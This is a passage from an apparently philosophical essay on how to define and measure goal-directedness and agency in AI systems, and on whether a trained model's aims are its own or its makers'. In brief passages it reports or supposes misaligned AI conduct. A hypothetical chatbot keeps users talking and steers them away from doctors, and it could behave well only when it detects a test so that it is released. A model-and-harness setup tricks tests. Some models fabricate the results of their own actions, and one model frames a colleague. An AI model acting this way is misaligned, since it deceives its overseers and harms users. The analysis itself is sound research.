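Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to record. Suppose a chatbot runs in a loop. An observer who records only the text on the screen sees it answer questions, carry on for an hour without further input, and change how it answers after a user corrects it. It seems to meet all three criteria. An engineer who also records the weights sees a fixed function whose input changes. Both descriptions are accurate, but at the engineer's level of abstraction the chatbot isn't adaptable, because none of its rules has changed.

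Floridi and Sanders used their criteria to argue that artificial systems could be moral agents without having minds. Deborah Johnson objects that the level of abstraction they choose leaves out the designers. Someone who records only a chatbot's inputs and outputs leaves out what the company that trained it did, so the company's absence from the record is not evidence that the chatbot acts independently.

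This is a good objection to that conclusion but not to the method, because an observer can also choose a level that includes the designers. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents.

The criteria also don't mention goals, so a program that responds to its input, changes state on a timer and occasionally rewrites its own rules at random would satisfy all three without pursuing a goal.

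### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test for goal-directed systems. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

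Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose to go 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, 0.30.

Suppose researchers put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going left now gives it a 70 per cent chance of getting the cheese, so a mouse that is after cheese will switch. It will also switch if the researchers leave the cheese as it was but change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. If they make both changes, going right is best again. A mouse that chooses the better side in all four set-ups is responding to where its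 choices lead, since a habit of going right would fail in two of them.

The test works only if the mouse can find out about the change. If the researchers move the cheese once without warning, a mouse that wants it may still go the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes a system can take into account when it settles on its behaviour from changes that come afterwards, and only the first kind tests for agency.

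A thermostat isn't an agent by this test, because if someone rewired its heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to new consequences but the finished policy, whose weights no longer change, generally doesn't.

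Their test therefore takes account of the designers whom Johnson accused Floridi and Sanders of leaving out. It also suggests that a simple artefact's goal-directedness may come largely from the people and processes that made it.

Language models are probably an exception to the claim about finished policies. A developer can tell a model in its prompt that the heater now cools the room, and the model may stop switching it on in the cold although its weights haven't changed. If it reliably made such adjustments to bring about the same outcome, it would pass the test without retraining. A failure would leave open whether the model lacked the goal or hadn't understood the message.

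### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The test Kenton and colleagues proposed gives a yes-or-no result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Dennett's idea to define a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

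A goal alone doesn't predict how often the system will fail. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does. When there is only one decision, this policy chooses action a in situation s with probability

π_β(a | s) = exp(β × U(a, s)) / [sum of exp(β × U(b, s)) over every available action b]

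Here U(a, s) is how much the action is expected to contribute to the goal, and β is how consistently the system pursues it. If β is 0, the choice is random. A large β means that the system nearly always takes the best action, and a negative β means that it tends to avoid the goal. The score of a system with policy π is then

MEG(π, U) = max over β of E_π[sum over decisions of (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))]

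where n is the number of options at each decision and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm rewards the goal for giving a high probability to the system's real choices, and the second subtracts the score for guessing. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but with logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. One bit is the most a system can score on a single choice between two options.

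Suppose a coin is equally often to the left or right of a system. The system can see the coin, but it goes right in 90 per cent of trials whichever side the coin is on.

| Position of coin | Share of trials | System goes right | System goes towards coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Right | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 100% | 90% | 50% |

If the goal is "go right", the best prediction is that the system will go right with probability 0.9. The average logarithm of the probability this gives to its choices is

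0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.137 − 0.332 = −0.469

Guessing gives each option a probability of one half, and log₂ 0.5 is −1. Predictions based on the goal therefore score better than guessing by −0.469 − (−1), or about 0.53 bits per choice.

If the goal is "reach the coin", the prediction is that the system will go towards the coin with some probability q. It actually does so in half the trials, so the average is

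0.5 × log₂ q + 0.5 × log₂ (1 − q)

With q = 0.9 this is about −1.74, which is worse than guessing. The best value is q = 0.5, which gives −1, the same as guessing. "Reach the coin" therefore scores 0.

Now suppose the coin is always on the right, as it was during the CoinRun agent's training. Both goals then score 0.53, and no amount of data from these trials could distinguish between them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the conditions in which someone observes the system, and that a goal may predict well there only because it happens to correlate with the real one.

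The score of 0.53 could also come from a fault that makes the system veer right, rather than from an attempt to end up on the right. To check, researchers could reverse the steering in half the trials and make sure the system can tell which trials are reversed. A system that was trying to end up on the right would steer left in those trials. If the system being tested still steered right 90 per cent of the time, it would end up on the right in 90 per cent of the normal trials and 10 per cent of the reversed ones, or half of all trials. "End up on the right" would then score 0, for the same reason as the coin. This test combines the two methods by changing the consequences of the system's actions, as Kenton and colleagues do, to decide what MEG should measure.

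Researchers would have to include both kinds of trial. In the reversed trials alone, "end up on the right" would still score 0.53, because MEG scores consistently avoiding an outcome as highly as consistently achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that either pattern is unlikely to be an accident, though they also suggest a version that would give avoidance a negative score.

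Another limitation is that almost any behaviour can look goal-directed if the goal is the behaviour itself. A system that always produces the same sentence gets the maximum score for the goal of producing that sentence. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. Researchers have to choose outcomes beyond the text, such as whether a user sees a doctor, and they may not think of the one that matters.

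They also tested the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. The agent's score fell as they made its moves more random. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and gave the agent the best policy each time. Its score for the true goal also fell, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. The score stayed higher when a program searched for whichever goal fitted best. The agent went to the nearest target squares, so a goal covering only those squares predicted its moves better than its true goal did. An unexpected goal can therefore fit best even when the system has not departed from its purpose.

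Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat, or cheese now but not tomorrow. A researcher can move or replace the cheese to rule out some of these, but every goal can be divided further. They also point out that if there are two mice, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it, so calculating the best behaviour quickly becomes unmanageable.

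They are right that no experiment can single out one goal from all possible descriptions. But developers often need to compare only a few, such as long conversations and high ratings as goals of the talkative program. The problem of the two mice is more serious for systems such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, where each agent's behaviour depended heavily on the others'.

### Goal-directedness in language models

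A system can also fail to reach a goal because it isn't capable enough, and MEG doesn't separate this from a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

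Suppose choosing at random produces towers 15 centimetres high on average, and a model is able to build one of 17 centimetres but builds one of 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three, four or five blocks in a simulated world described in text. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a good estimate took several. In another, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version of this task, the model had to carry out its plan while the program sometimes replaced its action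 with a random one or inserted a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction. The last task combined all of these demands. To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers also tested it separately on the steps, such as measuring a single block. They then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each step as well as it had in the separate tests.

Most models did not use their full abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

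The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not get it close to using its full abilities. The scores are a poor guide to current models, because the researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length before answering. They left those models out because they often made up the results of their own actions.

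A low score is also hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its prompt. They point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A low score might therefore be a sign that the model is pursuing brevity instead.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's behaviour and its internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and mazes with more walls, but it did no worse when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal.

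The researchers then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of the model's mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of trials. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent in identical mazes without a key.

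This resembles the game-playing agent that kept collecting keys it no longer needed, except that nobody had rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for collecting keys in these mazes. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model learned from its training text that keys in games are usually worth having. The effect was fairly weak, so it looks more like a distraction from the goal in the prompt than a rival goal.

To see what the model represented internally, the researchers trained a small network, or probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activity before the model began to reason. The probe got about 70 per cent of squares right. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but located the walls much less precisely. When the model made a wrong move in the real maze, that move was correct in the probe's version 58 per cent of the time, on average. Many of the model's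 errors may therefore come from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

The map that the probe recovered would be strong evidence of a goal if the model used it, but Arghal and colleagues could not show that it does. They replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the places where the probe had worked had no effect.

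Persistence is another common sign of a goal, but it can mislead. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a task in which people and models could leave their current goal for a better one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and once in each. GPT-5 was more persistent than the human participants and completed slightly fewer goals on average, about 36.7 compared with 38.6. A system that keeps a goal when a better one is available may be strongly committed to it or just slow to change what it is doing, and measuring how long it persists doesn't distinguish between the two.

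### Where the system ends

All these tests assume that we already know what the system is. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is one of several choices an observer has to make before measuring agency. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, divided into four, and argue that each depends on a reference frame:

- Boundary: there is often more than one place to draw it. When a person uses a stick, the stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity.
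- Source of action: what counts as the source depends on which causes the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues concede that their own test can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- Goal: one can find a goal for anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees does so perfectly if that is its goal. The observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
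- Adaptation: the observer has to decide what counts as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not if only a change in the rule does.

Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame. Once an observer has fixed the frame by choosing the coin as the outcome and deciding how to score predictions, the goal "reach the coin" scores 0, whatever anyone thinks of the system. Agency in this sense is therefore not just whatever people attribute to a system.

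Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. The purpose of an inquiry can make one frame better than another. A passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured from the train or the platform, but someone who wants to know when she will arrive has good reason to use the platform. Physicists can also convert one measurement into the other, while Abel and colleagues don't yet have a way of converting between frames. They leave a precise definition of a frame and the principles for choosing one to future work, though they mention predictive power as a possible principle.

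The boundary matters a great deal for systems built on language models. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes the model from the harness and the environment. The harness is the software that manages the model's input and carries out its actions, and the environment is where those actions have effects. Suppose a programmer asks such a system to repair a program. The model suggests a change and the harness runs the program's tests. If any fail, the harness adds the results to the prompt and runs the model again.

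If we count only the model as the system, we have a function that suggests repairs. Suppose each suggestion independently has a 30 per cent chance of passing the tests, so the model usually fails. If we also count the harness and allow ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The larger system pursues the goal of passing the tests far more reliably with the same model, and much of its persistence comes from a retry rule that an engineer wrote by hand.

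Including the programmer in the system also changes its goal. She wants a program that works, and if she notices that a suggestion only tricks the tests, she can reject it or write better tests. The model and harness may therefore be very good at passing tests but poor at producing working programs, while the system that includes her is good at both. If she never looks at the code, including her makes little difference. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes this wider view, using the definition from Kenton and colleagues to describe agentic systems through the interaction of people, AI agents and their environment. However, counting the programmer and the model as one system doesn't make them a group agent, because that depends on how they organise their work together.

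Researchers can still investigate where a tendency comes from by changing one part at a time. They could run the same model in several harnesses and several models in the same harness. If one model cheats on the tests in every harness and the others never do, the tendency probably comes from the model. If the cheating appears only when a harness gives a certain model ten attempts, it depends on the combination, just as the Impressionist look of the picture depended on both the paintings and the prompt. The system's boundary then has to include both the model and the harness, because testing either one alone would miss the behaviour.

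### What a high score leaves unproved

Suppose the talkative program passes these tests as well as any system could, and "keep the user talking" predicts its behaviour almost perfectly even when researchers change which replies keep the user talking. This would be good evidence against a mere habit, but it would not show how the program produces the behaviour. In a small enough set of tests, a table listing the right reply to every message could score just as highly. Dennett's opponent would have no reason to care about the difference, since her predictions would be equally good. A realist about goals would care whether something inside the program represents long conversations and guides its replies, and the maze experiments show how hard that is to establish.

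Researchers also can't tell from the score where the goal came from, since AlphaGo would score highly for the goal its developers gave it. A goal that fits a system's behavior in the situations they tried may not fit its behavior in others. The talkative program might pursue long conversations with adults but not children, or in English but not French.

A high score for the intended goal also doesn't prove that a system pursues that goal. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with other goals could behave well in a test, or deliberately fail one, when doing so served those goals. If the talkative program could tell test conversations from real ones, it might send every test user to a doctor so that its developers would release it. "Get the user to a doctor" would then perfectly predict its behaviour in the tests.

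## Whether a learned aim is still its makers' aim

AlphaGo pursued victory as consistently as any human player, but its developers chose that goal and wrote the reward for it. Many philosophers think artefacts get all their purposes from people in this way. If they are right, an aim a system learns in training belongs to someone else, even if the system passes every test for goal-directedness.

### Borrowed purposes

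The argument concerns what philosophers call intentionality, which covers much more than intending to do something. A state has intentionality if it is about something, as a belief can be about the weather, or directed at something, as an aim is directed at an outcome. A shopping list is also about something, but only because someone wrote it as a reminder to buy milk and eggs. If a snail crawled through spilt ink and happened to leave the same marks, they would not be about anything.

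John Searle, the best-known defender of this contrast, held that the list's intentionality is derived, while people's thoughts have original, or intrinsic, intentionality. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the symbols by their shapes and passes out the answers that the rules prescribe. The people outside find the answers sensible, although he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand its symbols, which have meaning only for the people who write and read them.

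Giving an artefact more abilities doesn't obviously change this. Dennett opposed the view that it changes nothing, and he thought the examples he used to present that view were persuasive but did not amount to an argument. On this view, a printed encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things only because people made it to be useful to them. If they put the text into a computer that answers typed questions, a user might feel that she is talking to someone, but the computer is still a reference tool. A chess program has a goal, and some of its internal states stand for positions on the board, but people gave it the goal for their own purposes.

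Deborah Johnson took a similar view of computer systems in 2006, when she distinguished the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user. In a web search, for example, the designers meant to build something that finds pages, the user wants a train timetable, and the system is set up to turn typed words into a list of results. Tollon explains that a hammer isn't set up in this way, because it contains no specification of what to do with a nail. Johnson therefore allowed that computer systems have intentionality, but she held that it comes entirely from designers and users, who have the beliefs and desires, and that design and use wholly determine it.

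Johnson's view is hard to maintain for trained models if it means that people's intentions determine what a model ends up aiming at. In two of Golechha and colleagues' runs with Olmo 7B, which differed only in their random starting point, the model framed a colleague at very different rates. The researchers had the same intentions both times, so their intentions can't explain the difference. Johnson could reply that neither copy would have had any tendencies at all if people hadn't built and used it. That is true, but we can't work out from it what those tendencies are.

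Popa makes the strongest case about goals. She argues that human goals are part of what makes a system a minimal agent, because the norms behind its agency come from the people who design, train and approve it. Suppose her program that monitors mental health receives an ambiguous message. It might overestimate the user's risk of self-harm and advise the user accordingly. Tracing the program's calculations would explain how it reached this decision, but not why the decision was sensible. It was sensible because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

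Popa contrasts such programs with animals, whose behaviour we can explain by survival and reproduction without mentioning anybody's project. If scientists built artificial organisms that could reproduce, she argues, we would explain even their offspring by the aims of the research. For instance, the scientists might have let the organisms breed because it used fewer resources than making each generation from scratch. Likewise, she argues, a learning system may keep the behaviours that work best, much as evolution does, but a human design guides the process.

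### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett agreed that artefacts have only derived intentionality, but he denied that people have any other kind. He began his case with a device that accepts quarters in an American soft-drink machine.

When someone puts a quarter into a coin-operated device, the device goes into a certain internal state and accepts the coin. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight puts it into the same state. The device follows the laws of physics in both cases, and accepting the disc is a mistake only because the people who built and own the device want quarters.

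Now suppose someone installs the device in Panama. Quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have different designs from American quarters, but American mints struck them from the same stock, and standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. The device works exactly as before, but now it is right to accept a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a worthless disc.

Dennett thought the moment when the device's purpose changes depends on why it is there. If a Panamanian drinks company chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, it identifies the first one correctly. If it arrived by accident, accepting that first coin means nothing, and the device acquires its new purpose only when somebody sees a use for it.

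The purpose of Dennett's device changes although nothing inside it does. The CoinRun agent's researchers, by contrast, wanted it to reach the coin all along, and moving the coin revealed what the agent had already learned in training. A system in new surroundings can therefore depart from its original purpose because people now want something else from it, as with Dennett's device, or because it never learned what they wanted, as with the CoinRun agent.

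### The robot and the sleeper

His other thought experiment involves a machine that can plan. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for over four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. A fixed installation in a good location couldn't move if somebody decided to put a motorway there, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

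Since you will be asleep, the robot has to find its own energy, recognise dangers and make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it has to compete with their robots for supplies and decide when to cooperate with them. You design it to put your survival above everything else, but it will form secondary goals, and some of them may lead to projects that last a century. It may even act against your interests despite your best efforts, since another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for some other cause.

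If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then so does this robot, however well it plans and argues. Dennett pointed out that people are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve their genes. Genes can't look ahead or react quickly, so they benefit from bodies with brains that can, just as the sleeper benefits from the robot. If the robot's purposes are borrowed because it exists to serve someone else, ours are borrowed from our genes or, more exactly, from the process that selected them.

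Dennett argued that natural selection can be a source of purpose even though it has no mind, because it can favour something for a reason without representing that reason. For example, it favoured hearts because they circulate blood, not because they beat with a pleasant rhythm. Similarly, a newly hatched cuckoo has a good reason to roll the other eggs out of the nest, since this removes competitors for food, but it does not know that reason. Dennett concluded that if any intentionality is original, it is natural selection's, and that everything people mean and want derives from it.

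The argument can also be used to reach the opposite conclusion. If what matters is having been built to serve something else, then either the robot's purposes and the person's are both derived, or neither are. Someone who is sure that her purposes are her own can therefore conclude that having been built for a purpose doesn't make all one's later purposes derived. Dennett himself remarked that people can learn to ignore the interests of their genes and decide for themselves what matters most. His robot can likewise abandon the sleeper, whether or not we call its intentionality derived.

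### Two replies to Dennett

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied to Dennett's essay "The Myth of Original Intentionality", which contains an earlier version of the robot story. In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), they identify four claims that he appears to make:

- Humans lack original intentionality.
- Humans have only derived intentionality.
- There is no distinction between original and derived intentionality.
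- There is no such thing as original intentionality.

They argue that he establishes none of these claims for the contents of thoughts. The claims also conflict, since nobody can have only derived intentionality if there is no distinction between the two kinds.

Adams and Aizawa hold that street signs and words get their meaning from thoughts, and that thoughts don't get theirs from anything else that has meaning. They add that if language came first and thoughts got their meaning from it, then language would have meaning that it didn't get from anything else. They also reject the comparison with genes. A person may be born with some knowledge, but genes don't use it to represent anything in the way a town council uses a stop sign to tell drivers something. Natural selection may explain how people came to have thoughts without being what gives those thoughts their meaning.

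The English words a language model produces mean what English speakers use them to mean. But its developers don't use its internal states to communicate, and mostly can't read them. In this respect the developers are more like the genes than the council. So if those states represent anything, the usual reason for calling an artefact's meaning derived doesn't apply to them. This doesn't show that they have original intentionality, or any intentionality at all.

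Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, also distinguishes what helps explain a feature from what the feature is derived from. His shirt is white partly because he did not drip coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his being careful. Calling a computer's intentionality derived is a stronger claim, that the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. A corkscrew is supposed to open bottles simply because someone designed it, or others of its type, for that.

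Natural selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, so it explains what her own heart is supposed to do only if hers is the same type of thing. Nanay argues that there is no good way to define the type. Defining a heart as whatever has the function of pumping blood assumes the very function that needs explaining. Shape can't define the type, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Neither can common descent, because an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian have a common origin but are different types of part. He concludes that Dennett has not shown that human intentionality is derived in the way a computer's is, though he doesn't claim that this prevents computers from thinking.

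Biologists recognise hearts in very different species, so this may be more of a problem for definitions than for explanations. Either way, Nanay's contrast relies on a programmer having designed what the computer does. The developers of a trained model instead designed the process that produced its behaviour, so the model is a mixture of his two cases.

### What training selects for

Dennett drew on the work of Ruth Millikan, whose *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) explained functions in terms of history. Roughly, she argued that a part has the function of doing something if earlier parts of the same kind did it and this helps explain why the part exists. Making a sound isn't a function of the heart, because the sound doesn't help explain why animals have hearts. A part can have a function it fails to perform, as a malformed heart does. Philosophers call such functions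 selected-effect functions.

Whether training counts as selection depends on how selection is defined. Nanay quotes the philosopher of biology David Hull, who defined it as repeated cycles in which things are copied and interact with their environment, and the interaction affects what is copied next. Reinforcement learning fits this definition fairly well, because the model tries out various responses, each response is scored, and the training procedure makes responses like the successful ones more likely. Training a model to predict the next word fits less well, because the computer calculates directly which way to adjust each weight and doesn't have to try out alternatives. But in both kinds of training, the effects of the model's earlier outputs on its score help explain its current weights, and Millikan's account seems to require only that.

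Training avoids an objection to explanations by natural selection. Nanay reports Elliott Sober's argument that selection only eliminates and never creates. Suppose an animal is born with a useful mutation and survives, while her brother lacks it and dies. Her daughter has the useful trait because the mutation occurred and she inherited it, and the brother's death made no difference to that. Karen Neander and others have disputed the argument, but it doesn't arise in training, because the reward changes the same model that makes the next attempt. It is also easy to tell whether the copies a company releases are of the same type as the model it trained, since they have exactly the same weights.

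Training can therefore give a model functions, but these need not be the ones its developers intended. Sober distinguished selection *for* a property from selection *of* the things that have it. If a sieve lets only small beads through and all the small beads happen to be green, there is selection of green beads, but selection for small size.

The talkative program's reward depended only on the user's rating, not on whether anyone had seen a doctor. If users who were helped sometimes gave higher ratings, training selected to some extent for helping them. But with lonely users, the program scored well because it kept them talking. On Millikan's account, prolonging conversations is therefore one of the program's functions, because it contributed to high ratings as pumping blood contributes to survival. In this case, the behaviour that earned the reward determined the function, not the designers'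 goal.

In CoinRun, by contrast, training selected for reaching the coin, which is what the researchers wanted. The agent earned points by touching the coin, and going right earned points only because it led there. On a selected-effect account, the agent failed to perform its function when it later ran past the coin, and it did not gain a new one. Yet the goal of reaching the coin would poorly predict what it did. A function that comes from training can therefore differ from the goal that best predicts a system's behaviour, even when that function matches what its makers intended.

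The same gap exists in animals. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. The signal from its eye to its brain may have meant that a fly was there, which was wrong, or that something small and dark was moving, which was right. Frogs evolved this response because it caught flies, which favours the first description, but the frog's eye responds the same way to flies and pellets. Dennett thought that when the history and use of a response fit two descriptions equally well, no further fact settles which is right.

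The philosopher Fred Dretske hoped that learning would supply such a fact. He told Dennett that an artefact couldn't have original intentionality when it was made, but might acquire it by learning from its environment. Its states would then have functions that came from its own history and not from its engineers. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the time when a state is acquiring its meaning and the time when its meaning is fixed and it can be wrong, and that there is no such line.

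For many machine learning models, learning has a definite end, because the developers freeze the weights. This answers Fodor's objection about where learning ends better than anything in an animal's life could, but it doesn't give Dretske what he wanted, which was for learning to settle what a state represents. The coin was always at the end of the level during the CoinRun agent's training, so nothing there could have taught the agent to distinguish "coin" from "end of the level", and its states remained as ambiguous as the frog's.

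Developers also select among versions of a model. They release some, discard others, and can withdraw a version after release. Chai and Railton mention a release of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because a change, apparently meant to make it more agreeable and supportive, had made it increasingly sycophantic and less useful. A company that releases a program because it seems to get people to a doctor resembles the Panamanian company that chose the coin device for what it could do. The talkative program may then have two conflicting functions, and we don't have to treat only one as real. Training selected it for prolonging conversations, and its developers selected it for getting people help.

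### An end that serves no designer

Popa treats behaviour that designers didn't intend as a failure of the design. If a rover on Mars learns better ways of getting around and then falls into a hole, it has failed to explore the planet. If her mental-health program decides too early that a user has recovered, it has failed to monitor the user's health. A toy robot that runs around a flat and injures a child still has the goal of entertaining the child, but it has broken another norm, safety. In each case, we can identify what went wrong from the designers' goals and values.

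None of these systems competently pursues an end that its designers didn't have. The rover gets stuck, the program misjudges a patient, and the toy pursues the intended end too roughly. The talkative program also fails by its designers' standard when it changes the subject to keep a user from calling a doctor, so Popa is right to call this a design failure. But to predict what the talkative program will do next, we have to assume that it is trying to prolong the conversation, because we can't predict this from its designers' goal.

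This weakens one of Popa's main reasons for focusing on human goals. She argues that the workings of a learning system are largely hard to understand, while the goals behind its design can be understood if the designers are open about them. An investigator can therefore compare what the system does with what it was designed to do, which works well for detecting that something is wrong. But if the system has learned a different goal, the investigator also needs to know what that goal is, and the design documents won't contain it.

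Popa also cannot call the program's goal a sub-goal, because a system that understood its situation would drop a sub-goal once it stopped serving the higher goal. For example, a navigation program that has planned a route over a bridge will choose another route if the bridge closes. Training made the talkative program prolong conversations because long ones led to high ratings, but the program keeps prolonging them even with a user who rates short ones highest. With that user, the tendency serves neither the developers' wish to help people nor the ratings they chose as a substitute.

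This is a problem for the claim that human goals are part of what artificial agency is. If a system exercises agency only when it serves a human goal, the program isn't exercising agency when it steers a user away from a doctor, even if it does so as skilfully as it does anything else. It would be odd if its agency depended on whether it was being useful to its designers. But if the program is an agent whenever it pursues an end skilfully, at least one of its ends is not a human goal.

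Popa could retreat to a weaker claim, that there would be no artificial agents unless people had goals and built systems to serve them, which seems true of current systems. She could also point out that, on her view, a machine only behaves as if it were following a goal, and the goal belongs to the people involved, but in this case none of those people has the goal the machine appears to follow.

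### Where an aim came from and whose it is

People often have aims that came from somebody else. Suppose a father pushes his daughter towards medicine from an early age, and she grows up wanting to be a doctor. Years later he begs her to take over the family shop instead, but she still wants to be a doctor. Her aim came from him, but it is no longer his and doesn't depend on what he wants now. By contrast, a shop assistant who stacks the shelves only because the father asks her to will stop when he no longer wants them stacked.

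"Derived" can mean that an aim originated with someone else, or that it still depends on what someone else wants or means. Searle's contrast is mainly about continuing dependence. If everyone began to use red octagonal signs to mean "drive faster", the signs would no longer mean "stop", regardless of their original meaning. The coin device in Panama also depends on what people now want, because its new owners changed what counted as a mistake without altering its mechanism.

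A model's aim may or may not change when the people behind that aim change their minds. If a user asks for a cheap flight and then asks for a train instead, a model that follows instructions well will start looking for trains. Its aim of finding a flight depended on the user, much as the stacking depended on the father. The talkative program's tendency doesn't depend on anyone in this way. Its developers never wanted long conversations for their own sake, so they can't end the tendency by ceasing to want them. They would have to retrain the program, add an instruction that works, or switch it off.

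A tendency that nobody wants is not necessarily the machine's own aim in the strong sense that the daughter's ambition is hers. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads five degrees too low. With the dial at 20, it keeps the room at 25, which nobody chose, and it will go on doing so whatever anyone wants. We would call this a fault and fix it. The talkative program differs from the thermostat in how many ways it can reach its end and how well it adapts them to each user, and Chai and Railton's list of capacities treats such differences as matters of degree.

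### What it would take for an aim to be the system's own

Tollon thinks we should avoid the word "autonomy", the usual term for what the machine lacks. He relies on Richard Alterman's argument that engineers can't draw a clear line between getting a system ready and letting it run. When a running system hits an error, they take it back, correct it and start it again. Its intelligence is therefore the joint work of people and machine. Tollon suggests we ask in what ways such a system's behaviour is independent of its designers, instead of whether the system is autonomous.

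His question suits the talkative program well. Its long conversations result from its developers' actions, because they chose the ratings and the users to train it on, but depart from their purpose. Calling the program "autonomous" would hide this difference. The departure may also be temporary, since in Alterman's cycle developers who notice it can train the program again. Tollon expects that machines will eventually set their own goals and update their own programming, and he accepts that "autonomous" would then fit them, but he doesn't argue for this prediction.

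Tollon also objects to Johnson's claim that human decisions are free in a way that no machine's are. The claim assumes that free will is incompatible with determinism and that people have it anyway, which many philosophers reject. Tollon points to accounts of autonomy that don't need this assumption, such as those that define it as the ability to govern oneself or to act without coercion or manipulation.

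Formosa and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent must have authentic values, meaning values that don't result from manipulation, oppression or undue influence, and must be able to reflect on them critically. They draw on Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. They argue that current AI systems can adjust their behaviour in response to feedback but can't revise their basic values. They compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because the systems' values are imposed from outside by training, data and feedback.

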